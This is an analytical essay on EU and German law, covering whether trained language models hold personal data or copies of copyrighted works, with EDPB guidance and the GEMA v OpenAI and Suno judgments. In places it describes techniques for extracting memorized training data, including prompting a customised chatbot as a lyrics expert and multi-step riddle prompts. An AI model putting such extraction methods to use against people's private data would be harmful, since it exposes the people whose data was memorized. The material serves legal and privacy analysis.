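In May 2025, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned to start on 27 May. Hamburg's data protection commissioner gave his views at the hearing on 22 May, and the court refused the injunction the next day (OLG Köln, *KI-Trainingsdatensatz*, 2025).

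The court had to decide whether Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and whether the interests of the people concerned overrode it. It did not have to decide whether the finished model would be personal data, and did not. It remarked that AI systems are not the same as a "data archive" and usually consist only of parameters for calculating probabilities. That sounds like Hamburg's paper, but the court also recognised a legally relevant risk that the AI would "remember" personal data, so that the data could be reconstructed and appear in its output. It counted this risk and the difficulty of deleting data after training against Meta, but concluded that these and other burdens did not outweigh Meta's interest, given the measures Meta had taken to reduce them.

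Two of the court's factual assumptions bear on how serious the risk is. The court thought that information occurring only once in the training data would probably be lost among the rest. The tests on Comma support this, since the model rarely reproduced passages that appeared only once in its training data. The court also accepted that if Meta left someone's data out of future training, the information would gradually fade from the model. This is less certain, because Eichin and colleagues found much less fading for passages that occurred only a few times. The information also would not fade from copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

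Because these were urgent proceedings, Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to a federal consultation in summer 2025, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch called the judgment an extreme example of weighing interests on the basis of mere assertions. She also suspected that the court had not understood that Meta was training a general-purpose model.

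### Did Hamburg change its mind?

In the same submission, Pesch wrote that Hamburg had explicitly abandoned its 2024 position at the Cologne hearing. She cited two independent sources but did not name them. The judgment records the commissioner's views on Meta's legitimate interest, whether it needed the data, and what users could expect, but these questions are separate from whether a model stores personal data.

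Pesch also pointed to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a public notice dated 27 May. It warned users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that nobody can currently remove its influence. This warning is odd if the authority believes that training removes all references to individuals. Still, data can influence a model without remaining in it as personal data, so the notice is not a retraction of that view.

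The authority was clearer in its annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. It wrote that the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, which it had helped to prepare, replaced the "Hamburg theses", and that it now applied the opinion. This confirms the substance of Pesch's account, though not what the commissioner said at the hearing. The authority did not admit that the theses had been wrong. It described them as distinguishing the model, as the engine, from the AI system, as the vehicle, which is much milder than the original claim that models store no personal data.

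Hamburg's supervision has changed less than its legal position. According to the HmbBfDI report, the authority still concentrates on the safeguards in the AI system. In October 2025, it finished examining LLMoin, a text assistant for the city's administration. It found that the filters and standing instructions sufficiently limited the risk of someone unlawfully extracting personal data from the language model, given that only a limited group of staff would use the assistant. LLMoin also has a list of blocked names, so the operator can act on objections and requests for erasure without changing the model. The authority itself began using LLMoin in November 2025.

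The old reasoning still appears in some cases. A Fraunhofer institute develops the video surveillance software that a police project trains on footage from two Hamburg squares. The institute told the authority that the models store only abstract parameters and no personal data. It also argued that recovering specific footage is virtually impossible, partly because Hamburg's recordings make up only a small part of the training data. The authority raised no fundamental objection. Under the EDPB's approach, the second argument is the one that matters, and extraction tests could check it.

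Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, did not try to stop Meta's training either. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says* that Fuchs had considered an urgent freeze but thought a German ban was not a suitable way to settle a Europe-wide disagreement.

### The German federal consultation

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, a separate authority from Hamburg's, announced a public consultation on AI models in July 2025. In the announcement, the commissioner stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both word for word and in substance (BfDI, 2025). The commissioner was therefore asking what follows from this legally and technically, not whether it happens.

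The consultation had eight questions, which Damien Desfontaines (2025), in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, gives in English along with his answers. They asked:

- when a language model could count as anonymous;
- what technical measures organisations use against memorization;
- how great the risk of extraction is;
- whether answering a prompt counts as processing the personal data in the weights, even if the answer contains none;
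- what experience people have with methods for estimating what a model has memorized;
- how much personal data the models they know have memorized;
- how they respond to requests for access, correction or erasure;
- what else matters for protecting personal data in models.

Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, answered that a model trained on most of the web cannot realistically be anonymous. He argued that nobody can filter out all the personal data before training, because what counts as personal depends on context. A description of someone could come from a short story or from a harassment campaign. He added that models memorize some of the data and that users can get it out by asking ordinary questions. He also objected to measuring the problem in percentages, since failing to protect 0.01% of those in such a dataset could put half a million people at risk.

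The evidence about any one person doesn't fully support his conclusion, but a model is not anonymous if it holds extractable data about even a few people. He also points out that attacks improve, so a test can show only the minimum a model has memorized. He recommends that experts probe each system by hand, because developers can easily tune a model to pass automated tests.

Pesch was more cautious about the law. She noted that the law treats data as either anonymous or not, whereas the effort needed to identify someone varies. A model could therefore be legally anonymous even though someone can extract personal data from it, if the effort required makes this unlikely. But she considered it highly likely or even certain that someone will identify at least some people from public general-purpose models, because researchers keep trying and succeeding. She wanted developers to produce their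 own studies of the risk, since the GDPR puts the burden of proof on them.

She also distinguished the model from its use. A company that uses a language model for a narrow task normally adds little to the risk that someone will extract the original training data. In that case, regulators should concentrate on what the company does with the model and on any personal data it used for fine-tuning. This position gives businesses much of what they wanted from Hamburg's paper without the claim that models store no personal data.

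The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) also rejected a single answer for all models. It wanted regulators to consider whether someone could identify a person with reasonable effort, and whether a model was public or only for internal use. It added that language models are not databases. That is true but, like Hamburg's argument about tokens, it does not show that they hold no personal data.

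The question of whether answering a prompt processes memorized data could have the widest consequences. Desfontaines argues that it plainly does, because the model uses that data every time someone queries it. If he is right, a company that asks a model to summarise an invoice is processing the data of everyone whose data the model has memorized, including people who have nothing to do with the invoice. Research on models' internals gives him some support, because models seem to use many of the same internal mechanisms for memorized text as for language in general. But that overlap also makes it difficult to show that one person's data affected a particular summary. Courts or regulators may have to decide whether such a diffuse contribution counts as use.

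Two of the federal authority's staff presented the results from 30 submissions, more than half of them from business, in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, January 2026). A sixth of the answers were that language models are always anonymous, a sixth that they never are, and two-thirds that it depends on the risk in each case. Public bodies were among those at both extremes. One repeated Hamburg's argument that a model is a mathematical abstraction and so always anonymous. Another set out conditions for anonymity but considered them unrealistic in practice, so it treated no model as anonymous.

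Respondents also disagreed about the risk of extraction. Bortnikov and Gosten report that respondents described it as real or high in 37% of answers, low in 27%, reduced by safeguards in 16%, and variable in 11%. In the remaining 9%, respondents held that models never yield personal data because they generate everything anew. Some of those who saw little risk argued that models only output data about public figures, who have different expectations of privacy. That may reduce the harm, but public figures' data is still personal data.

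Respondents agreed more about individual rights. In 76% of answers, they wanted to deal with requests through the AI system, for example with filters, and only 4% thought that unlearning could be used. The presenters described filters as treating the symptoms, but also as the only practical option at present. These figures count the opinions of a small group that chose to take part, so they don't measure how much personal data models hold. Few respondents defended Hamburg's original position, even though business dominated the group.

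The presenters noted that the view that models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion. They accepted that personal data exists inside a model only in an abstract form that nobody can read, but concluded that people can still extract it. The federal authority thus agrees with Hamburg's description of the weights but rejects the conclusion Hamburg drew from it.

Germany's federal and state authorities also meet in a joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz. Its resolution of 12 December, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), calls for new rules on personal data in the development, training and operation of AI models.

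### Authorities outside Germany

Denmark's authority took a similar view before Hamburg's did. According to HmbBfDI, the Danish authority held in its October 2023 guidance on public bodies' use of AI that a model contains no personal data because, like a statistical report, it is merely the result of processing such data. Nolte and colleagues reply that nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name and get information about that person. Even a statistical report can reveal personal data if one of its figures describes a single individual. The Danish position also conflicts with the EDPB's later opinion that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

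France's authority, the CNIL, followed the EDPB in guidance published in 2025. It said the GDPR applies to many models trained on personal data because they can memorize it. The CNIL expects a developer who considers its model anonymous to document why, including with tests of whether attacks can recover personal data.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had accepted earlier, in AI guidance last substantially updated in 2023, that a model can contain personal data by design or by accident. Some older kinds of model, such as support vector machines, keep individual training examples because they need them to work. Others may hold personal data that their developers never meant them to keep. The ICO decides whether data are anonymous by applying its "motivated intruder" test, which VISCHER describes as whether a determined person with average skills and no prior knowledge could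 identify someone using only legal methods. Asking a chatbot a plain question would easily fall within those limits, but some of the more elaborate extraction attacks might not.

In April 2023, after temporarily blocking ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority required OpenAI to let people have inaccurate data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. These requirements applied to the service and did not depend on whether the model's weights store personal data.

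A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. Under the amendment, a developer can't rely on Hamburg's argument that weights are only abstract numbers, but it can still dispute whether its system can output information about a particular person.

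## When does the European Data Protection Board treat a model as anonymous?

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR's definition of personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had just argued that such models do, and the Irish authority noted that its European counterparts had no common position. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, Irish commissioner Dale Sunderland expected the answer to help his office deal with companies about to launch new models and with the many AI complaints it had already received.

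In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued on 17 December 2024, the EDPB said that only some models trained on personal data are anonymous, so authorities have to examine each model separately.

The opinion guides national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate. It does not bind developers or courts. It still carries more weight than ordinary advice, because if an authority does not follow an EDPB opinion, another authority or the European Commission can ask the EDPB for a binding decision under Article 65 of the GDPR.

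### Models built to give out personal data

The EDPB considers that a model built to provide information about particular people can never be anonymous. Its examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data it was trained on.

The EDPB did not say whether a general-purpose chatbot's model belongs in this group. Although developers do not build chatbots to reveal private details such as a schoolteacher's birthday, they do want them to answer questions about presidents and film stars. For that reason, a strict authority could decide without running any extraction tests that such a model is not anonymous.

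### The test for other models

For models with other purposes, the EDPB rejected the idea that weights are too abstract to be personal data. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and that information can relate to someone even if only a machine can read it. What matters is whether anyone can realistically get it out. A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant:

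- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The EDPB uses "direct extraction" chiefly to mean working the data out from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. Calculating a passage's probability from downloaded weights seems to count as direct extraction, while typing questions into a chatbot is querying. In both cases, an authority has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else, including people not meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use.

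The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a model fails if someone can realistically obtain data about even one of them. A public general-purpose model seems unlikely to pass, since most will readily give a famous politician's date of birth. The test therefore matters more for narrower models, such as one a company trains to sort its mail. A model that fails because it gives a politician's date of birth may still hold nothing about the schoolteacher, so she would need evidence about her own data.

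### What the developer has to show

The burden of proof is on the controller, which for a new model is normally the developer. An authority should agree that a model is anonymous only if it has received sufficient evidence. If it can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may conclude, without first extracting any data, that the developer has breached the principle of accountability. Such a finding would not establish that the weights hold personal data.

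The EDPB lists the kinds of evidence that authorities may consider, but says that none is conclusive. For the training data, authorities should look at how the developer chose its sources, which ones it excluded, whether it could have used anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out irrelevant personal data.

Other evidence concerns the training itself. The EDPB mentions regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. It puts more emphasis on privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. In its simplest form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

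P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding one record can make any result at most about 11% more probable. If the teacher's date of birth appears in three records, the limit for all three rises to about 35%. The guarantee is therefore weaker for repeated facts, which are also the ones models are most likely to memorize.

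Filters on a model's output are weaker evidence that the model is anonymous. The EDPB notes that they may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries without making it harder to extract it directly from the model, and it wants authorities to consider both routes.

Authorities should also consider how often, how widely and how well the developer has tested the model against attacks. The EDPB's examples of attacks include membership inference, regurgitation of training data, and attempts to reconstruct that data from the model. Testing can never rule out every possible attack, because passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. But the law requires the risk to be insignificant, not zero. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

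Finally, the developer should document all of this, including who tested the model, when and how. The EDPB suggests also recording the ratio of training data to parameters. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, since a model with very few parameters per training token can still memorize a whole book.

### If the training was unlawful

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained without a legal basis. If the model still contains the personal data, the breach can affect whether the developer can lawfully use it later. Developers often rely on a legitimate interest, and the unlawful training counts against them when an authority weighs that interest. Authorities can also fine the developer or order it to erase some or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself.

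A company that deploys someone else's model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB expects the company to consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. Providers of high-risk systems have to declare under the EU's AI Act that they comply with data protection law, but authorities don't have to treat that declaration as conclusive.

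If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The GDPR still covers any personal data that users type in. Authorities can also still penalise the developer for the unlawful training, so anonymity protects the model's later users more than the developer.

### The same data in different hands

In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case that bears on AI models. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each carried a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, found that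 the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who commented, their comments could be anonymous for Deloitte but personal for the SRB. The Court did not need to decide whether Deloitte could identify them, because the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself knew when it collected their comments, and so applied either way.

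Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as rejecting the view that data are personal for everyone as soon as anyone can identify the person. He also points out that this relative approach has limits, since a recipient must be unable to undo the coding or identify people by other means, and must not pass the data to someone who can.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation on 7 July, apply the same approach. They can be used to compare the positions of a developer, a company that downloads the weights, and someone who can only send queries.

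The developer has the weights and usually the training data. If the weights hold the schoolteacher's date of birth, the developer can search the training data for the page that mentions it and use the page's wording as a prompt. The developer also has to consider what other people can do. Under the draft, if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data on, and can't rule out that the recipient has realistic means to identify someone, the data are personal for both the holder and the recipient. This applies to a developer that publishes its weights.

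If a company downloads the weights and decides how to use them, whether the model is anonymous for that company depends on its own means of identifying people. Deloitte lacked a list that only the SRB had, but this company may need only the teacher's name to extract a fact about her, and anyone who knows her can type that. The EDPB warns against relying on a company's lack of motivation to identify someone, which is hard to prove and may change. A licence that forbids extraction is only a contract, so it doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

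The company has a better argument that the model is anonymous if the model outputs the data only when the prompt contains a long passage from a document the company can't obtain. The same weights could then be personal data for the developer, who has the document, and anonymous for the company. This argument fails if the document is on the public web.

Someone who can only send queries to a model doesn't control its weights and probably doesn't process any personal data in them. But if the chatbot gives a business the teacher's date of birth, that answer is personal data in the business's hands. The operator also has to consider what users can do, because the test covers the means that other people are reasonably likely to use.

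### Three criteria for anonymity

The draft updates guidance from 2014 with three criteria. Data that meet all of them are anonymous. If the data fail any of them, the holder has to investigate further before deciding whether the data are anonymous.

No Record Isolation means that the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. No Linkage means that nobody can match the data with information about the same person from elsewhere. Both criteria are easier to apply to a table than to a model because, as the EDPB observed in its 2024 opinion, models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link directly.

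The No Inference criterion matters most for models, and the EDPB discusses them under it. Someone who prompts a model with what they already know about a person may learn something new. This violates the criterion only if the inference is both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depend on the data being tested, rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population.

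Suppose a model guesses from her German-sounding name that Anna Lindner, the invented teacher from Graz, speaks German. The guess is specific but not meaningful, because the model could make it about anyone with a similar name. If the model gives her date of birth because it was trained on her school's website, the inference is both specific and meaningful.

The EDPB would prefer to trace how an inference arises, which researchers can't yet do reliably for facts in large models. When tracing isn't possible, it suggests comparing how well the inference works with and without Anna's records. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without her records, and A the process that turns the original data into the data under test. If the inference works equally well with A(D) and A(D′), it does not depend on her records.

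For an AI model, A is the training, so this means comparing the model with a reference model that never saw the data, which is rarely practical for a large commercial model. If a controller can do neither, it may try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge. That argument would be weak for a fact such as a president's date of birth, because the EDPB's examples of general knowledge are statements about groups, and the GDPR also protects public facts about individuals.

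The draft's discussion of accuracy may be more helpful to developers. In one example, an analyst estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets only one right, with no way to tell which. The EDPB concludes that this does not violate No Inference. A model that invents birthdays for thousands of private individuals and occasionally gets one right is a similar case.

A model that gives unreliable answers may still not be anonymous. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB included inaccurate data among the personal data that someone might extract from a model. A false answer, such as ChatGPT's output that a Norwegian man had committed murder, can also do serious harm if people believe it. And users can sometimes judge which answers to trust, for example by checking whether a date stays the same when they reword the question.

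### A model fine-tuned on patients' letters

Under the relative approach, the same model can have a different status in different places. Suppose a hospital replaces the patients' names with codes in 20,000 discharge letters, then fine-tunes an open model on them so that the model can draft new letters. The hospital has not designed the model to reveal information about patients, so the two-part test applies.

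Removing the names may not make the model anonymous. A letter about a 34-year-old woman from a small village who has a rare disease could still identify her. The hospital might also train the model on each letter several times during fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to memorize it. If someone can extract the letter from the model, the hospital can match it to its own records, so the model is personal data for the hospital.

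The hospital might then give the model to a university that conducts its own research and has no access to the patient records. In a similar case in the draft, a hospital gives an independent institute excerpts from patient records, and the EDPB would judge from the institute's position whether the excerpts are anonymous. The model could be anonymous for the university if its staff have no realistic way to identify the patients. The university would also have to consider leaks and dishonest employees.

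If the hospital publishes the weights, the patient's neighbours can download them. A neighbour who knows her age, her village and roughly when she was in hospital could put these details in a prompt and learn her diagnosis. If this is reasonably likely to work, the published model is not anonymous.

The draft also covers membership inference, which could reveal that the person a letter is about was a patient. But a tester usually needs the letter to run the test, and anyone who has the letter already knows the person was a patient.

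### Web scraping and the proposed reform

On the same day in July 2026, the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines contain no test for when a model is anonymous, but in them the EDPB assumes that some models hold personal data. It warns that, with current technology, nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. It recommends measures against memorization, such as removing duplicates from the training data. If a developer expects its model to output personal data, the output has to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

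The draft is stricter about especially sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, but a developer that scrapes the web will probably collect some by accident. The EDPB suggests that the prohibition may then apply only within the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", as the Court of Justice once held for search engines. To qualify for this narrower prohibition, a developer has to try to keep such data out of the training set, delete what it finds, test whether data can be extracted from the model and filter the model's output. After release, whoever uses the model in an AI system has to keep monitoring the output. The EDPB adds that unlearning might replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

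These measures can help a developer comply with the GDPR even if they don't make its model anonymous. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for acknowledging how hard it is to make a model unlearn something, but argues that the EDPB's requirements don't always account for this. The criticism is fair when a person asks for deletion, because the EDPB can't make a developer do what is technically impossible.

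The EDPB took comments on the web-scraping draft until 30 October 2026. Both July texts are consultation versions, so the final guidelines may differ.

The definition of personal data may also change. Chiara describes the European Commission's 2025 proposal as an attempt to write recent judgments, particularly the SRB one, into law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition and, as White reports, add standards for pseudonymisation. Their position would leave the relative approach in place, because the Court derived it from the current definition. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR reform, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates members on privacy.

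### How small is "insignificant"?

The EDPB gives no number for an insignificant likelihood, so developers cannot easily tell when they have done enough. Even a number would be of little use unless the EDPB specified whose chance of success it describes. Suppose one query in a million about the schoolteacher produces her true date of birth. A neighbour who asks ten times has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it. Someone who runs a million automated queries has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, but would need a way to recognise it among the wrong dates.

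In the EDPB's defence, the Court of Justice uses the same word, and the effort and legal obstacles involved vary from case to case. In *Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn says it thinks the EDPB has set a strict standard and left some of the most pressing questions open. But it also thinks firm answers would have been unwise while the technology is changing so quickly.

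This is a good reason not to set one figure for all models. But an authority can still state, in a particular case, what kind of attacker it has in mind and how many attempts that attacker could make. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 100,000 tries for extracting text from books. Without such a statement, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, and Gibson Dunn warns that national approaches may diverge.

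### When attacks improve after release

A model's legal status can change without any change to its weights. Extraction results depend heavily on the method, so a model that passes today's tests could fail better ones next year. The EDPB accepts that if identification becomes realistic, data that were anonymous become personal again, and whoever controls their processing has to comply with the GDPR. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster.

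The operator of a hosted model can respond by adding protections or withdrawing the model. Published weights are a bigger problem because nobody can recall the copies. A company that downloaded an anonymous model in good faith could become responsible for personal data it did not know it had.

The EDPB recommends that developers take foreseeable technology into account from the start, leave safety margins and reassess regularly. This won't protect every company that downloads a model, but fixing a model's status on its release date would be worse for the people in its training data, because they would have no rights over the model when extracting their data became easy. The best time to insist on a wide safety margin is before publication, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

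### Harm from combining fragments

A test that examines each output separately can also miss a disclosure. A model might reveal in three different answers that a school has a maths teacher who plays the cello, that one of its teachers was born in 1983, and that a cellist at the school is being treated for depression. Each answer alone might not identify anyone, but someone who knows the staff could combine them and learn about one teacher's health.

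The legal test does cover this. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB recognises that a combination of details can identify someone even if each detail fits many people. It also wants data to be checked against all three criteria again once someone has linked it with other information. The weakness is in the testing, because many of the attacks the EDPB lists target one record or one missing detail at a time. A developer could pass them without trying to combine the answers, and would then have shown less than the law requires.

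The anonymity test also deliberately excludes inferences that combine facts supplied by a user with a model's general knowledge. A user might give a model several harmless facts about the teacher, and the model might infer from general medical knowledge that she is probably ill. This can harm her even if the model was never trained on anything about her. The inference would not make the weights personal data, because it doesn't depend on her records. The GDPR would still apply to a company that asked for the inference and used it, so she would have a claim against that company but not over the model.

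## What have copyright cases decided about copies in model weights?

Copyright judges have had to consider particular works in particular models, because someone who sues over a copy in the weights has to prove that it is there. Their judgments therefore contain the most detailed findings by any court on what weights hold, whereas most data protection authorities have discussed in general terms whether weights can hold personal data. The two best-known judgments, from Munich and London, came a week apart in November 2025 and appear to contradict each other.

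### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided mostly in GEMA's favour. Its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

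Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?", and then requested the chorus and the first two verses. For some tests, they set up custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off and described them as experts that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. That description may have made the model more likely to recite lyrics, but it didn't contain any of them.

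The chatbot's answers were altered versions of the lyrics. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, writes on his blog TechnoLlama that it produced 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad" and just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken", but as few as 15 words of some other songs, with invented text mixed in.

The court inferred memorization from these answers because the lyrics were in the training data, very simple questions had produced recognisable versions of them, and the texts were too long and complex for this to be chance. OpenAI objected that users can provoke a chatbot into producing almost anything. It demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 questions, each with a one-word answer. The questions asked, for example, for another word for "without breath" (*atemlos*), six times six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which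 also means "new"). Together, the answers made up lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court replied that this supported GEMA, whose lawyers had needed none of that steering. This was a good reply, because OpenAI's riddle supplied the lyrics word by word, while GEMA's questions gave little more than the title.

By the standards of extraction research, the evidence was strong for some songs and weak for others. The 70 words of "Über den Wolken" are far more than the roughly 38 that researchers usually look for, even though researchers normally also give the model the preceding text. A garbled 15-word passage is much weaker evidence. Testing songs released after the models' training would have shown how much of a lyric a model can guess from the song's title. The court mentioned another possible check, measuring the probability the model assigns to each token, but considered comparing the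 texts sufficient. It also found that the models had taken in the complete lyrics, which the short answers could not establish. The outcome did not depend on that finding, because the order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

### Why the court treated the weights as a copy

In German case law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A vinyl record does this indirectly, since people need a player to hear the music. The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that anyone with a screen and a chatbot could make them perceptible.

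The court considered it irrelevant that weights express only probabilities. EU law covers copies in any form, including MP3 files, which leave out the parts of a sound that people cannot hear. In the court's view, it was enough that training had enabled the model to generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

OpenAI also argued that a copy has to be a distinct record that someone can locate in the model. The court disagreed, comparing the weights to a type of JPEG file that spreads an image's information throughout the file. Some legal scholars had drawn a similar requirement from a 2018 case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to protect the taste of a cheese because taste is too subjective to identify precisely. The Munich judges read that case as about what counts as a work, and nobody doubted what the lyrics were.

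The court did not decide how memorization works. According to OpenAI, the weights reflect relationships and patterns that the model learned from the whole training set. The court held that it did not matter whether this was called storing, copying or reflecting patterns, because the model contained the lyrics in a form it could reproduce. This is sensible, because nobody has yet isolated a component that holds a paragraph, and a claimant who had to point to one would lose even over Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*. But it also means that the court inferred what the weights contain from the model's outputs.

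The court also said that weights can be a copy of a work even if extracting it is difficult and requires full access to the weights. It did not need to decide this, because GEMA had obtained the lyrics by asking the model for them. The point could matter a great deal for a text like *The Da Vinci Code*, much of which Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorized but would practically never output. The judgment gives no minimum probability of output, so it is unclear whether such passages would count as "perceptible".

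### The data-mining exception and the order

If developers have lawful access to a work, EU copyright law lets them copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Rightholders can opt out, and GEMA said it had, but the court decided this part of the case on a different ground.

The court divided a model's life into three phases: preparing the training data, training the model, and using it. The data mining exception covers copies that a developer makes in the first phase. The analysis itself needs no permission, because copyright does not protect the non-creative information in a work. But memorized lyrics stay in the model after training and serve no further analysis, so the court held that the exception did not cover them. OpenAI had described the reproduction of training data as a "rare bug", but this did not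 help its case, because an accidental copy is not made for data mining.

The court also refused to extend the exception to memorized works by analogy. It reasoned that rightholders receive no payment under the exception because the copies it permits hardly affect them, whereas a copy in a commercial model does affect them. The judges added that only the developer can control the risk of memorization.

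The court also wrote that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology. This remark could have much wider effects. Guadamuz, who otherwise approves of the distinction between analysis and memorization, objects that it makes the exception conditional and seems to assume that models always memorize. The evidence supports his second objection, since most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorized little or nothing of most books. The remark could also mean only that the exception does not cover the works a model has memorized, which would have been enough to decide the case about nine songs.

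The Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and held it liable for damages. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA lost only its claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

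The order about the models is much harder to obey than the one about the answers. When Guadamuz later asked ChatGPT for the words of "Über den Wolken", it refused on copyright grounds. But a refusal leaves the lyrics in the weights, and unlearning methods cannot yet remove them reliably. HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. If that is right, OpenAI might comply with the order about the models by keeping the weights in another country, even though they would still contain the lyrics.

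OpenAI's appeal was pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in summer 2026, according to HLC and the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Criticism and a second judgment

Guadamuz also objects to the court's description of lyrics as stored in a model. He argues that copyright gives authors control over reproduction, not memorization, so judges should look only at what a model outputs. Outputs are the best evidence available. But if judges considered nothing else, a developer could publish weights from which anyone could recover a whole novel, and no copy would legally exist until somebody entered a prompt, which would be an odd result.

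Another objection, made by Sag in *The Fallacy of Compression*, is that AI models are not compressed versions of their training data in the way that an MP3 file is a compressed version of a song on a CD. Sag is right about the training data as a whole, because a model has no room to keep most of it. But the Munich judges used the MP3 comparison only for lyrics they had already found to be memorized, and it works reasonably well for those.

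More generally, Haviv (2026) points out that courts rely on research about memorization even though it remains unclear how memorization in a model relates to copying in copyright law. Some memorized text, such as verses from the King James Bible, has no copyright. Researchers also measure memorization in tokens, while a judge has to ask whether those tokens include anything creative.

The same chamber of the Munich court applied its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the AI music generator Suno. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that the dispute was about the compositions of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", not their lyrics. GEMA gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and the musical style, but no instructions about the melody, and needed between four and 176 prompts per song. The court found that two versions of Suno's model had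 memorized the works. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered the company to stop storing them as parameters in the model. This judgment is not final either.

If a song comes out once in 176 attempts, the chance of getting it on any one attempt is about 0.6%. The Munich court considered this too unreliable for one of GEMA's other claims, which required that people could get the song whenever they chose. The court still found that the model's weights contained a copy.

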